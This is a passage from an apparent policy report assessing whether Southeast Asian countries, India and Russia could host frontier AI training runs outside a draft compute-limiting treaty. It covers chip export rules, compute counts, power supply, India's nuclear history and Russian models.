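The American rule of 19 November 2026 controls where chips go and who uses them. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, writes that the exemption depends on monthly reports.

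The second part applies worldwide. Suppliers need a licence for chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Computing power is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 does 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so its TPP is about 15,800:

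12,000,000 ÷ (989 × 16) ≈ 760 H100s

At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in 39 days. In 90 days they could do 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the draft treaty's limit. A 10^26 FLOP run would take them more than ten years. The rule therefore makes it hard to train a frontier model on rented chips, but still allows runs that the draft treaty would ban. The draft's threshold for monitoring is 16 H100s, almost 50 times lower than 760.

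A customer might try to rent 700 chips from each of many data centres. Morrison Foerster explain that the rule counts the chips in linked data centres together, meaning those that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Training one model across several sites would probably link them, but the American government would still have to find out that the sites were working together.

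The rule does not limit how many chips Malaysia can accumulate, though the earlier AI Diffusion Framework would have. The framework set a country allocation of 790 million TPP in total for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). That is enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run in two months, but Megaspeed alone seems to have imported about three times as much. Washington never enforced the framework and formally scrapped it in the November rule.

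The monthly reports may be the most useful part of the new rule for an agreement, because Washington could use them to learn where American companies keep their chips in these countries. The exemption for American companies would have to end.

In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security also warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, stricter licensing or a lower status in the American export system. Members of an agreement could use much the same measures against a non-party.

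### What happened next

Lenders reacted before the rule came out. In October, seven banks had lent DayOne another 15 billion ringgit ($3.67 billion) for Johor, doubling its financing there (Hsiao, 2026, *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*). A month later, investors began to expect new controls. By 13 November, banks had paused about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres. YTL Power, which owns YTL's data centre business, lost an eighth of its market value that week.

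The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) relays a Financial Times report of 26 November that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners not to ship servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro told their customers about the halt. According to Inquisitr's *Nvidia orders 4-country server shipment halt, Financial Times reports* (2026), the companies were still working out how to comply with the rule, and it was unclear whether the halt was temporary.

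Nvidia's halt in shipments is good evidence that a supplier can close a market quickly. Washington had asked for licences, but a week after the rule took effect Nvidia had stopped shipping altogether. Nvidia was under unusual political pressure at the time, so it may have been more cautious than normal. But Dell and Supermicro went along with the halt, and a treaty backed by two great powers would presumably put at least as much pressure on all three companies.

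The halt does not affect chips that are already installed. The first test of those will come around 17 February 2027, when data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies will need a licence to continue. If they continue without one, they face "future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to a company waiting for next year's chips, but it would matter much less after a full cut-off. Some operators may challenge the rule in court or object during the comment period, which runs until 19 January. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable.

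None of the four governments defied Washington. On 10 November Malaysia's trade minister said there was no credible evidence against Megaspeed's local subsidiary, but three days later his ministry said it had not cleared the company and was checking whether any chips had left the country. Singapore called itself a trusted business hub and began talks with American officials about the rule, though it had complained a few days earlier that the United States gave it little help with a 2025 investigation. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce said the country was prepared for the rule and would look more closely at data centres. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it would affect them.

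### Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore

Thailand is the closest substitute for Johor. Its data centre market is growing faster than any other in the region. An analyst at the property company Savills told Reuters that developers were building larger campuses in the south and showing more interest as Malaysia tightened its scrutiny. Reuters also reports that Chinese companies train models in Thailand. If Malaysia joined an agreement and Thailand did not, some of Malaysia's Chinese customers could move there, though they would need chips that Thailand may not have.

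Indonesia looks like a weaker candidate on the available evidence. When its police raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary at the FBI's request, they found server racks without chips, which suggests that nobody installed the chips there.

Singapore is wealthy and has many experienced engineers, but the shortages that sent data centres to Johor also limit what it could host. It may matter more for the companies based there. DayOne and Megaspeed are headquartered in Singapore, so if Singapore joined an agreement, it could order them to stop serving forbidden projects in Malaysia. Its membership would make Johor harder to use as a haven, whatever Malaysia's government decided.

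### Would Malaysia stay outside?

Data centres have become a large part of Malaysia's economic plans. According to Teoh, they made up 43.9% of all approved investment in the first half of 2026, compared with 0.4% in 2021. In *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, Mustaffa (2026) puts data centre and cloud investment at 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) in the first nine months of the year, and reports that projects that rely on Chinese demand are now at risk. The government would find it painful to lose this business, but much of it depends on American chips.

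Malaysia has tried to work with both the United States and China. Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war* describes this as a dilemma for the whole region, where governments must decide whose technology to build on while also keeping restricted chips from being diverted. Under membership A, the dilemma would largely disappear, because both powers would want Malaysia to join and both could tell their companies to leave if it refused. Malaysia would lose most of its customers by staying outside, so it would very probably sign.

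Under membership B, Malaysia would have to choose between its Chinese customers and its American suppliers. Its response in November suggests that it would give way to Washington, at least formally. The greater danger is that it would sign the agreement and then enforce it badly. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said on 13 November that Malaysia is a trading nation that welcomes investment and wants companies to follow the rules. But his officials can't easily check whether they do, because data centre operators don't have to disclose who their customers are.

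### Which runs are within reach

The table assumes that all four countries stay outside and that suppliers cut them off in late 2026.

| Size of run | Membership A | Membership B |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Feasible in all four | Feasible in all four |
| 10^26 FLOP | Possible in Malaysia if a local company controls enough chips | Probably feasible in Malaysia for a Chinese developer |
| 10^27 FLOP | Out of reach | Out of reach on the chips now installed |

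Malaysia almost certainly has many times the 320 H100s needed for a 10^24 FLOP training run. Its neighbours could easily buy that many before a cut-off, and the smuggling cases suggest they could probably get them afterwards too.

The chips needed for a 10^26 run are probably in Malaysia, but under membership A, American and Chinese companies would be under orders to stop using them. The government would need a local owner such as YTL to have 32,000 H100s or their equivalent in one well-connected cluster. YTL Power could afford that many, at about a tenth of its market value, but it is unclear whether it has them. The run would also need a foreign team willing to defy its own government. This makes Malaysia a less likely host than the UAE, even though it probably has more data centres running.

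Under membership B, a Chinese developer could bring its own engineers and would need less than a tenth of the 700 megawatts that already serve the Chinese market. The chip owners might refuse, particularly if they were American or Singaporean. The developer's chances will also be worse if the February deadline drives Chinese customers out of the large clusters before an agreement begins.

A 10^27 FLOP training run on H100s would take 450 megawatts, a third of Malaysia's operating data-centre capacity. Chinese customers nominally have enough power there, but about two-thirds of it would have to supply suitable AI chips, which is very unlikely. Johor's planned data centres could provide the power for such a run within a few years. Nvidia would have to supply the chips before a cut-off, so much depends on how long its halt lasts. As in Saudi Arabia, Huawei could not make up the shortfall soon.

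## India

India has no frontier AI developer, but its largest companies are buying tens of thousands of advanced chips and plan to run many of them themselves. India has also stayed outside a major arms-control treaty before, having never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It built nuclear weapons while other states refused to supply its nuclear program, and regained access to most civilian nuclear trade 34 years after its first test.

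### The IndiaAI Mission

The government's main AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has a budget of about 104 billion rupees ($1.1 billion). Companies bid to supply chips, which they continue to own, and the government subsidises the start-ups and researchers who rent them. According to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), the first round approved ten companies to supply 18,693 chips, including 12,896 H100s and 1,480 H200s, which have more memory than H100s but the same arithmetic speed. Officials put the total from all makers at over 38,000 by the end of 2025, and a new round will add 10,000.

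Those H100s and H200s could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in just under seven months at 40% of peak speed if they were all in one cluster. But they belong to ten companies with separate data centres, and some chips approved for supply may not be running.

Some of the capacity is idle. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," a senior official told Business Standard. The government therefore intends to let suppliers rent their chips to anyone in the world at commercial rates. If India stayed outside an agreement, this policy would let foreign developers train models there.

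By August 2026, the government had approved 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Even if every hour were on an H100, the total would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, an eighth of a frontier run. The chip-hour figure apparently leaves out the largest grants to model builders, since the government promised the start-up Sarvam 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million chip-hours.

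The Indian government's own supercomputers add little to the country's capacity for AI training. Prokerala's *India's supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific research* (2026) reports that the National Supercomputing Mission runs 40 supercomputers with a combined 68 petaflops. Supercomputer ratings normally use 64-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 does about 67 trillion operations per second, so the 40 machines together match roughly 1,000 H100s. ANI mentions an order for a 1.1-exaflop AI system, which would match about 1,100 more H100s if that rating is for 16-bit arithmetic.

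### Private clusters and gigawatt campuses

Private plans are far larger.

| Site | Owner and operator | Chips | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamnagar, first phase, 120 MW | Reliance | Nvidia GB300s | Installation began by June, full opening due in December |
| Jamnagar, 168 MW | Reliance, leasing to Meta | Undisclosed | Due by mid-2028 |
| Chennai | L&T, for an American cloud company | About 10,000 B300s, with more ordered | Contract signed by August |
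| Yotta's data centres | Yotta | 45,000 GB300s and 50,000 Vera Rubins | Order announced in August |
| Noida, 22 MW | STT GDC owns the building, Neysa runs the cloud | Up to 9,000 | Building open, service due in early 2027 |
| Hyderabad | AM Intelligence | About 9,000 Vera Rubins | Ordered, delivery due in early 2027 |
| Hyderabad, up to 1 GW | HyperVault, part of Tata | Undisclosed | Land secured |
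| Visakhapatnam, about 1 GW | AdaniConneX is developing it with Google | Undisclosed | First phase due in 2028 |

Reliance, the conglomerate controlled by Mukesh Ambani, matters most because it plans to own and run its chips. Ambani said in June that the company was already installing GB300s equivalent to more than 75,000 H100s "for AI inference", or running finished models (Yadav, 2026, *Reliance AGM 2026*). The full 120 megawatts could power over 200,000 H100-equivalents.

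New chips gain more from low-precision arithmetic in inference than in training, so inference figures tend to overstate their advantage in training. If Ambani counted each GB300 as 2.5 H100s, the usual ratio for training, the first batch has about 30,000 chips and could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in five or six weeks. If he compared the GB300's 4-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed, a ratio of about 7.5, the batch has only 10,000 chips and the run would take nearly four months. At Stargate UAE's power per chip, the full 120 megawatts would support about 150,000 H100-equivalents for training.

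The engineering group L&T has a contract to build what *Larsen & Toubro to build India's largest NVIDIA B300 AI Factory* (Business Standard, 2026) describes as the country's largest single cluster. *Индия строит гигантский кластер из 10 000 Nvidia B300* (Darth Sahara, 2026) gives its size as 10,000 chips, on a 250-megawatt site. The chips would need only about 20 megawatts, so L&T has plenty of room to expand. In November it won a further order for B300s in Chennai, according to *L&T makes big AI push!* (India Blooms, 2026). A B300 is about as fast as a GB300, so the original 10,000 could also complete a 10^26 run in nearly four months.

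Yotta, an Indian cloud company, has announced the biggest chip order, described in Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026). The order's 45,000 GB300s alone could do 10^26 FLOP in under four weeks. But Yotta said in February that it would have 20,736 B300s running near Delhi by August, and L&T's claim to the largest single cluster that month suggests that Yotta's was late or split into several clusters. Yotta's British partner, Gorilla Technology, is deploying some of the chips, according to Rediff's *Gorilla Technology Boosts AI Infrastructure Collaboration With Yotta* (2026).

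Two smaller clusters should start in early 2027. In Noida, Singapore's STT GDC opened its building in November, but Neysa still has to install processors, networking and software before customers can use it (Makhana Mornings, *STTGDC Noida data centre*, 2026). For Hyderabad, AM Intelligence has ordered 9,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin "systems" (Free Press Journal, *Indian Firm AM Intelligence Places Order For 9,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin System*). These must be single chips rather than racks of 72, because the company plans to spend only a little over $8 billion on a full gigawatt of capacity across four countries.

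The gigawatt campuses are at an earlier stage and depend more on foreign companies. HyperVault, part of the IT company Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), secured 264 acres in Hyderabad in September, according to Business Standard's *HyperVault (a TCS arm) secures 264-acre land for Hyderabad AI data center* (2026). The Pioneer's *Tata group to build 1GW AI data centre campus in Hyderabad* (2026) reports that the company wants frontier AI developers as customers. OpenAI had already agreed in February to take 100 megawatts from HyperVault, with an option to grow to a gigawatt, though it is unclear whether this capacity will be in Hyderabad.

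*TCS commits $7.4B to a one-gigawatt AI campus in Hyderabad* (Stan, 2026) reports a cost of $7.4 billion, or $7.4 million per megawatt. This is less than the $12 million per megawatt that Epoch AI uses for an American site, excluding chips. Customers in Hyderabad would presumably supply their own chips.

Google is investing $15 billion in three campuses around Visakhapatnam, a port in Andhra Pradesh, according to Dhruvaraj (2026), in *Google’s $15 billion Vizag AI hub to support local AI services*. The New Indian Express' *AdaniConneX's Vizag data centres to use air cooling, cut freshwater consumption* (2026) gives their capacity as about 1 gigawatt. The developer, AdaniConneX, is owned equally by the Adani group and an American company. The state's chief minister, N. Chandrababu Naidu, has promised an opening on 15 August 2028, India's Independence Day (Aruna (2026), in *Google Data Centre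 To Be Inaugurated On August 15, 2028*). If Google installs its own chips there, India could do little with them without Google's help.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts Indian announcements of 3, 1 and 1 gigawatts, which together match the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. But it warns that projects of this size are riskier outside the United States and Europe.

### Electricity and water

India has ample electricity for a single run. Business Today's *Reliance AGM 2026* (2026) reports that Reliance is building a solar and battery complex in Kutch, near Jamnagar, to generate 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year, about 3% of national demand. These figures imply that national demand averages around 150 gigawatts. A 10^26 FLOP run on H100s would need 0.03% of that, and a 10^27 run 0.3%.

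Coal supplies about 70% of India's electricity, and most of it comes from Indian mines, so other states could not stop a training run by withholding fuel. India depends on China for much of its solar equipment, but installed panels would keep working if China stopped exports.

The reliability of India's electricity is a bigger concern than the total supply. Local outages and voltage dips are common enough that Indian data centres keep batteries and diesel generators. Training software regularly saves its progress, so a developer might lose only a few hours of work in a short failure. Frequent failures would be more serious, because power cuts can damage equipment that India could not replace after being cut off from suppliers.

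Water may slow the large campuses. Google chose air cooling at Visakhapatnam because its assessment "pointed to pressure on the local watershed", an executive told AFP (The New Indian Express, *Power, water, jobs*, 2026). Local activists still want a moratorium on new data centres across Andhra Pradesh. Reliance will cool Meta's data centre at Jamnagar with desalinated seawater (The Pioneer, *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre*, 2026). Water limits and local opposition would do little to hinder a 45-megawatt training run in a building that already has power and cooling.

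Delays also matter commercially. Building a year faster would move India from fifth to second place in the model in *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026).

### Public and private money

The IndiaAI Mission could afford to rent the chips for a frontier training run but not to buy them. The lowest bid for an H100 was around 140 rupees ($1.50) an hour. At that price, renting 32,000 of them for 90 days would cost about $100 million, less than a tenth of the programme's budget. Buying them would cost $0.8–1 billion, nearly the whole budget.

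A government that considered the project vital to national security could draw on much more money. India's defence budget for 2026–27 is about $83 billion, and a 10^27 cluster of GB200s and its building would cost roughly $8 billion. The harder task would be taking that money from the armed forces while India has tense borders with both China and Pakistan.

Most of the money for AI data centres is private. Reliance has promised $110 billion over seven years and Adani $100 billion by 2035, although companies often scale back such long-range promises. Among smaller projects, the IT company HCLTech plans a $4.4 billion data centre with Sarvam and the state of Odisha (Hsiao, *India's HCLTech plans US$4.4B AI data center*, 2026). Andhra Pradesh has approved another worth about $3.3 billion (Business Standard, *Andhra approves ₹31,387-crore green AI data centre project in Visakhapatnam*, 2026).

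Reliance and TCS have a lot to lose abroad. ANI's *Reliance AI Strategy* (2026) lists Google, Meta and Nvidia as Reliance's partners, and Meta has invested $5.7 billion in Reliance's telecoms business. TCS earns about half of its revenue in North America. If India became a haven for training outside the agreement, the government might have to compel Indian companies to take part.

### Access to American chips

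India faces fewer US export restrictions than Saudi Arabia or Malaysia. The United States put India in the favoured country group A:5 in 2018. Indian-owned companies can import advanced chips without a licence because India is not in any of the country groups that require one. The November 2026 rule left India off the list that includes Malaysia, but the rule's worldwide limits on renting to Chinese companies also apply to Indian data centres.

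Yotta's GB300 order alone is equal to more than twice what the abandoned AI Diffusion Framework would have allowed the whole country by 2027.

In February 2026, India and the United States promised to increase trade in AI chips, and India joined Pax Silica, an American-led coalition that aims to secure the AI supply chain. But the United States could still add India to the licence list within days, as it did with Malaysia. It could justify this by citing smuggling, since investigators at C4ADS have already traced smuggled chips through India.

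### How large Indian models are

Sarvam has trained the largest Indian models whose details are published. Its two main 2026 models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token, so only those active weights count towards the computation.

| Model | Active weights | Training tokens | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | 10 billion of 105 billion | 12 trillion | 7 × 10^23 |
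| Sarvam 30B | 2.4 billion of 30 billion | 16 trillion | 2 × 10^23 |

Training India's Sarvam 105B took just under the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 140 times as much computation as Sarvam 105B did. The Emirati model K2-V2 took seven times as much, though India has far more engineers than the UAE.

BharatGen, a government-funded group led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, has released a model called Param2 with 17 billion weights. Even if all the weights were active, BharatGen would have needed to train it on 10 trillion tokens to reach 10^24 FLOP. The group has also promised a model with a trillion weights. Training it with 50 billion active weights on 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over the treaty limit but only 6% of a frontier run.

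A shortage of chips explains only part of the gap. Sarvam's six-month allocation could in theory have supplied 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the company's two models used about 4% of that. Experiments, failed runs and idle chips presumably account for much of the rest. A team in that position would struggle to use 32,000 H100s well, and many of the Indian engineers who have trained frontier models work abroad.

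The Indian government has not asked for a frontier model. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, argued at Davos in January 2026 that models with 20 to 50 billion parameters can do 95% of the useful work. This argument suits a country with few chips, and he might change his mind if India had more. Still, eight of the 20 foundation models that the IndiaAI Mission supports are small language models, and Sarvam's main selling point is its command of Indian languages.

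### Chips made in India

India's first large chip factory, which Tata is building in Dholera with the Taiwanese company PSMC, will make chips with 28-nanometre and older processes. TSMC makes the H100 with a process several generations newer. Nvidia's fastest 28-nanometre chip for AI, from 2015, did less than 1% as many operations per second as an H100, so a training run of 10^26 operations would need millions of them. A new chip design made on the same machines could do considerably better, but it would still need memory chips from abroad.

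Vaishnaw has spoken of reaching 7 nanometres by 2030. China's SMIC makes chips at about that level, but it has decades of experience and a large stock of foreign machines. Tata's factory is only now reaching production, so the date looks very optimistic. The Netherlands and the United States could also refuse to supply the equipment under either membership of the agreement.

India has no maker of high-bandwidth memory, and Micron's plant in Gujarat assembles and tests memory that the company makes elsewhere. Indian engineers design processors, including one at C-DAC, the state's computing centre, but C-DAC relies on TSMC to make its chip. In December, Google and Andhra Pradesh announced plans to assemble AI hardware locally, according to The New Indian Express' *Google takes Vizag AI hub beyond digital infrastructure* (2026). That could give India people and spare parts to repair servers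 after a supply cut-off. India is very unlikely to have its own training chips in useful numbers by 2030.

### What refusing the nuclear treaty cost

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows nuclear weapons only to states that tested one before 1967. India had not tested one by then, but its main rival, China, had done so in 1964, so joining the treaty would have required India to forgo nuclear weapons while China kept its own. Indian officials have called such rules discriminatory ever since. Arundhati Ghose, who negotiated for India on a later treaty banning nuclear tests, said in 1996 that her country would never sign "this unequal treaty". Two years later, Jaswant Singh, soon to be foreign minister, defended India's weapons tests in an essay called *Against Nuclear Apartheid*.

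India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor supplied by Canada that ran with heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use both for peaceful purposes and called the test a peaceful explosion. This is the closest parallel in India's nuclear history to a data centre full of American chips, because the suppliers had lost control of how India used what they had already supplied.

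Canada then ended its help, the main nuclear exporters agreed on common restrictions, and the United States stopped sending fuel to the reactors it had built at Tarapur. India bought fuel for Tarapur from France and later from Russia and China, and its engineers learned to build Canadian-type reactors themselves. The atomic energy department had planned 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000, but the country had under 3,000 that year. In 2008 its reactors were running at about half capacity for lack of uranium.

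Sanctions were only part of the reason. The physicist M. V. Ramana, in *The Power of Promise* (2012), places much of the blame on the atomic establishment. The weapons programme suffered less than the power stations because it needed much less material, and India tested five more devices in 1998.

In September 2008, under American pressure, the nuclear supplier states granted India a waiver to buy reactors and fuel without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In return, India put 14 of its 22 reactors under international inspection and repeated its promise not to test nuclear weapons again, but it kept the weapons it had. The foreign-policy scholar C. Raja Mohan, among others, has read the deal mainly as an American attempt to gain a partner as China rose.

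India would take a risk if it relied on its nuclear experience and refused an AI agreement in the hope that other states would eventually forgive it. A reactor can run for 40 years, and a 1970s design still makes electricity and plutonium. By contrast, a haven cut off from new chips would lose almost three-quarters of its share of the world's computing power in the first year, at the growth rate used earlier for the installed stock of chips. India could also mine some of its own uranium and build its own reactors, whereas no country makes leading AI chips alone.

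The nuclear comparison partly holds. A few bombs were enough for deterrence even though other states had thousands, and a state outside the agreement that wanted one forbidden model would not need to keep pace with the world's chip production. Better algorithms would make its old chips more useful each year. An Indian government might take some encouragement from the nuclear case if it wanted a single powerful model, but little if it wanted to overtake the frontier.

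In the 1980s, the United States refused to sell the Indian Institute of Science the Cray supercomputer it wanted. The Indian government responded by setting up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), which unveiled its own supercomputer, the PARAM 8000, in 1991. C-DAC was able to build it because India could still buy the processors, which were British. A cut-off under an AI agreement would prevent India from buying the chips as well.

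### What would India want?

The draft treaty is less unequal than the nuclear one, because it would stop the United States and China from training larger models too. India has accepted equal rules before. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons for all members, and had destroyed its stockpile by 2009.

Indian officials would have several objections to the agreement. Two foreign powers would lead the coalition, and their companies would keep the best existing models and most of the world's chips. Indian companies would have to stop far below the level American ones had already reached. The Indian government has defended its "strategic autonomy" for decades, so it would also dislike foreign inspectors in its data centres, although it accepted them at its civilian reactors in 2008.

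India's record at AI summits suggests that it prefers voluntary rules. It signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm from AI, co-chaired the Paris summit in 2025 and hosted the next one in February 2026. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the non-binding Delhi declaration. In Paris, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that "governance is not just about managing risks and rivalries" and asked for wider access to the technology. The government's 2025 AI guidelines include the principle "Innovation over Restraint". Signing such statements does not show that India would accept a cap on computation, but India would find it hard to claim that it had not been consulted.

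Under membership A, India would have no supplier of leading AI chips if it refused to join. The Soviet Union supported India during the Cold War, and Russia still sells it reactors and fuel, but Russia does not make leading AI chips. The United States would have less reason to grant a new waiver if it were enforcing the agreement alongside China. India would also gain from joining, because inspectors would check China's data centres. It would probably sign after hard bargaining over access to chips and models for permitted uses.

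Under membership B, signing would require India to stop while China continued, and the comparison with China mattered most in the nuclear case. India might stay outside, or ask for an exemption for as long as China refused to join. Washington would probably be reluctant to cut off a partner it wanted against China. The most likely breach may be a bargain, similar to the 2008 nuclear deal, that lets the parties keep selling India chips for projects they would forbid at home.

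### From 10^24 to 10^27

India could do a 10^24 FLOP run under either membership. Sarvam has nearly done one, and Indian companies own many times the 320 H100s needed.

India may already have the hardware for a 10^26 run. Reliance's first chips would be enough under membership A, if Ambani's account is accurate and the chips are in one well-connected cluster. No foreign operator could lock Reliance out. By late 2027, Yotta's orders should make it much safer to assume that India has the hardware. An Indian team would be attempting a run 140 times larger than its previous best, so help from a foreign developer or returning engineers could save it a year or more.

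Membership B would give India few additional chips. China could legally sell them, but India has kept Huawei out of its 5G networks and would be unlikely to trust the company with a strategic AI project. India's chance of a 10^26 FLOP training run would improve mainly if American suppliers kept delivering chips.

India could not support a 10^27 run in late 2026. Reliance's full first phase could complete one in a little over six months at 40% of peak speed, and Yotta's 95,000 chips could do it in about four, even if a Vera Rubin were no faster than a GB300. Either run might be possible in 2027 or 2028 if the chips arrive before a cut-off. An agreement that came into force in early 2027 would probably stop most of those chips from arriving under membership A, but under membership B it would do so only if the US government was willing to treat India as a haven.

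## Russia

Russia has been nearly cut off from suppliers of advanced chips since 2022, when the United States and its allies banned sales over the invasion of Ukraine. Russian companies still train models above the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. But they probably have fewer chips than a 10^26 FLOP training run needs, and in October 2026 Ukrainian drones put three of the country's main AI supercomputers out of service.

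### Imports since 2022

The American ban also covers most foreign-made chips through the foreign direct product rule. South Korea, Taiwan and Japan imposed their own bans, and Nvidia and TSMC stopped supplying Russia. Russian buyers turned to "parallel import", buying goods through traders in other countries without the maker's consent.

Russia's imports of AI chips and related parts were 84% lower in 2024 than before the war, according to United Nations trade data cited in *Putin wanted AI supremacy*, a Wall Street Journal report published by To Vima. China and Hong Kong supplied 92% of those imports, up from about 22% in 2021.

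Customs data can miss goods that traders disguise. T-invariant's *“Sovereign” AI on Chinese Chips* describes how Moscow State University bought Nvidia chips through a Chinese company for its MSU-270 supercomputer. The tender documents listed every component under an invented brand, SOLAR PEAK, but the specifications of the cables and other parts matched Nvidia's products.

At least one shipping route supplied Russia with AI chips in large numbers. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had sent 1,111 Dell AI servers to Russia in five months, for about $300 million. Each server holds eight chips, so Russia received almost 8,900, over a quarter of the 32,000 H100s that a 10^26 run needs.

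Imports have since become much harder. CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) cites estimates by the Russian AI company Kodik that parallel imports of servers with AI chips fell from thousands in 2024 to tens in 2026, and that delivery now takes six months instead of two. A 10^26 run would need 4,000 eight-chip servers, and a 10^27 run would need 40,000. Even at 90 servers a year, Russia would need more than 40 years to import enough for the smaller run. The worldwide chip shortage or a switch to Chinese servers, rather than enforcement, may explain some of the fall.

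Chips that do arrive are also harder to keep running. Dobrynin (2025) reports in *As DeepSeek Rises, Russia Falls Behind On AI* that Nvidia does not honour warranties on chips imported this way.

### Counting Russia's chips

Russian companies keep details of their data centres confidential, so any total is a rough estimate. The table combines the published sizes of machines built before the war with a figure for later purchases by Sber (Sberbank), the state-controlled bank that leads Russian AI development. An anonymous expert close to Sber's AI team gave Dobrynin that figure.

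| Owner | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Yandex: Chervonenkis, Lyapunov and Galushkin | 3,776 A100s | 1,200 |
| Sber: Christofari and Christofari Neo | 1,200 V100s and 792 A100s | 400 |
| Sber: bought since February 2022 | About 9,000, type unknown | 2,800 if A100s, 9,000 if H100s |

Sber has access to some Nvidia H100s. Its GigaChat team reported using 32 of them when it entered a model in MERA, a Russian benchmark. Nvidia began selling the H100 only after it had left the Russian market.

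The largest gap in the table is purchases by other companies and the state. If the "thousands" of servers in 2024 meant 2,000 with eight H100s each, they held 16,000 chips, though some of those may be Sber's. A reasonable estimate for the whole country before the October strikes is 5,000 to 25,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.02–0.1% of the world's total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%.

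Russia's academic supercomputers add little to its computing capacity. HSE University says its upgraded supercomputer reaches 3.5 petaflops and ranks tenth in the country. About 50 H100s could match it in 64-bit arithmetic.

Tom's Hardware's *Russia Plans to Use Banned Nvidia H100 GPUs* describes a Russian proposal for up to ten supercomputers by 2030, each with 10,000 to 15,000 H100s. One of the larger machines could have completed a 10^26 FLOP training run in just over six months, but there is no public evidence that Russia has built one.

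### The October 2026 strikes

Between 7 and 11 October, Ukrainian drones attacked Yandex data centres in Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) reports that all three Yandex supercomputers in the table went out of service indefinitely. The buildings draw in outside air for cooling, so smoke may have damaged servers that the fires never reached, because soot conducts electricity and can short-circuit the boards. Cleaning could take months, and replacing Nvidia chips could take years.

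Sber was among the targets of Ukrainian drone strikes on Russian data centres. The damaged sites held about 11% of Russia's data centre capacity, and full repairs could take up to six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). A cluster for a 10^26 FLOP training run would be an obvious target while the war lasts. Russia could build it in Siberia, much farther from Ukraine, or spread the chips over several sites, which would make training harder.

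### Russian models

Sber has trained several models that the draft treaty would have banned. SourceForge's *GigaChat 3 Ultra* lists that model's training corpus as 14 trillion tokens, while immers.cloud's *gigachat3 702b a36b preview* lists it as over 20 trillion. The table uses that range for all three recent models, though the two later ones may have used more or less.

| Model | Total weights | Active weights | FLOP for 14–20 trillion tokens |
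|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat 3 Ultra (2025) | 702 billion | 36 billion | 3–4 × 10^24 |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra (July 2026) | 432 billion | 28 billion | 2–3 × 10^24 |
| GigaChat 4 (November 2026) | 708 billion | 41 billion | 3–5 × 10^24 |

These runs are similar in size to the largest Emirati ones and several times larger than India's, but a 10^26 run would be at least 20 times bigger. Training GigaChat 3 Ultra would have taken about 1,000 H100s three months at 40% of their peak speed. Sber must therefore have had a working cluster of about that size, or a smaller one if it trained the model in 8-bit arithmetic, as it did for version 3.5.

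Experts put the cost of developing Sber's newest model at 4–6 billion roubles, or roughly $50–80 million, according to Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представит крупнейшую российскую языковую модель в конце ноября* (2026). Renting H100s for the final training run would cost $10 million or less, so most of the money presumably went on staff, data and experiments.

Sber seems to be well under a year behind the best open Chinese models on some measures. On the 15 tests in Sber's own model card, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* on Hugging Face, its model averages 60.1, against 61.0 for DeepSeek V3.2, which came out seven months earlier. Several of the tests are in Russian, which favours Sber. On a test of practical command-line work, GigaChat scored only 13 against DeepSeek's 29.

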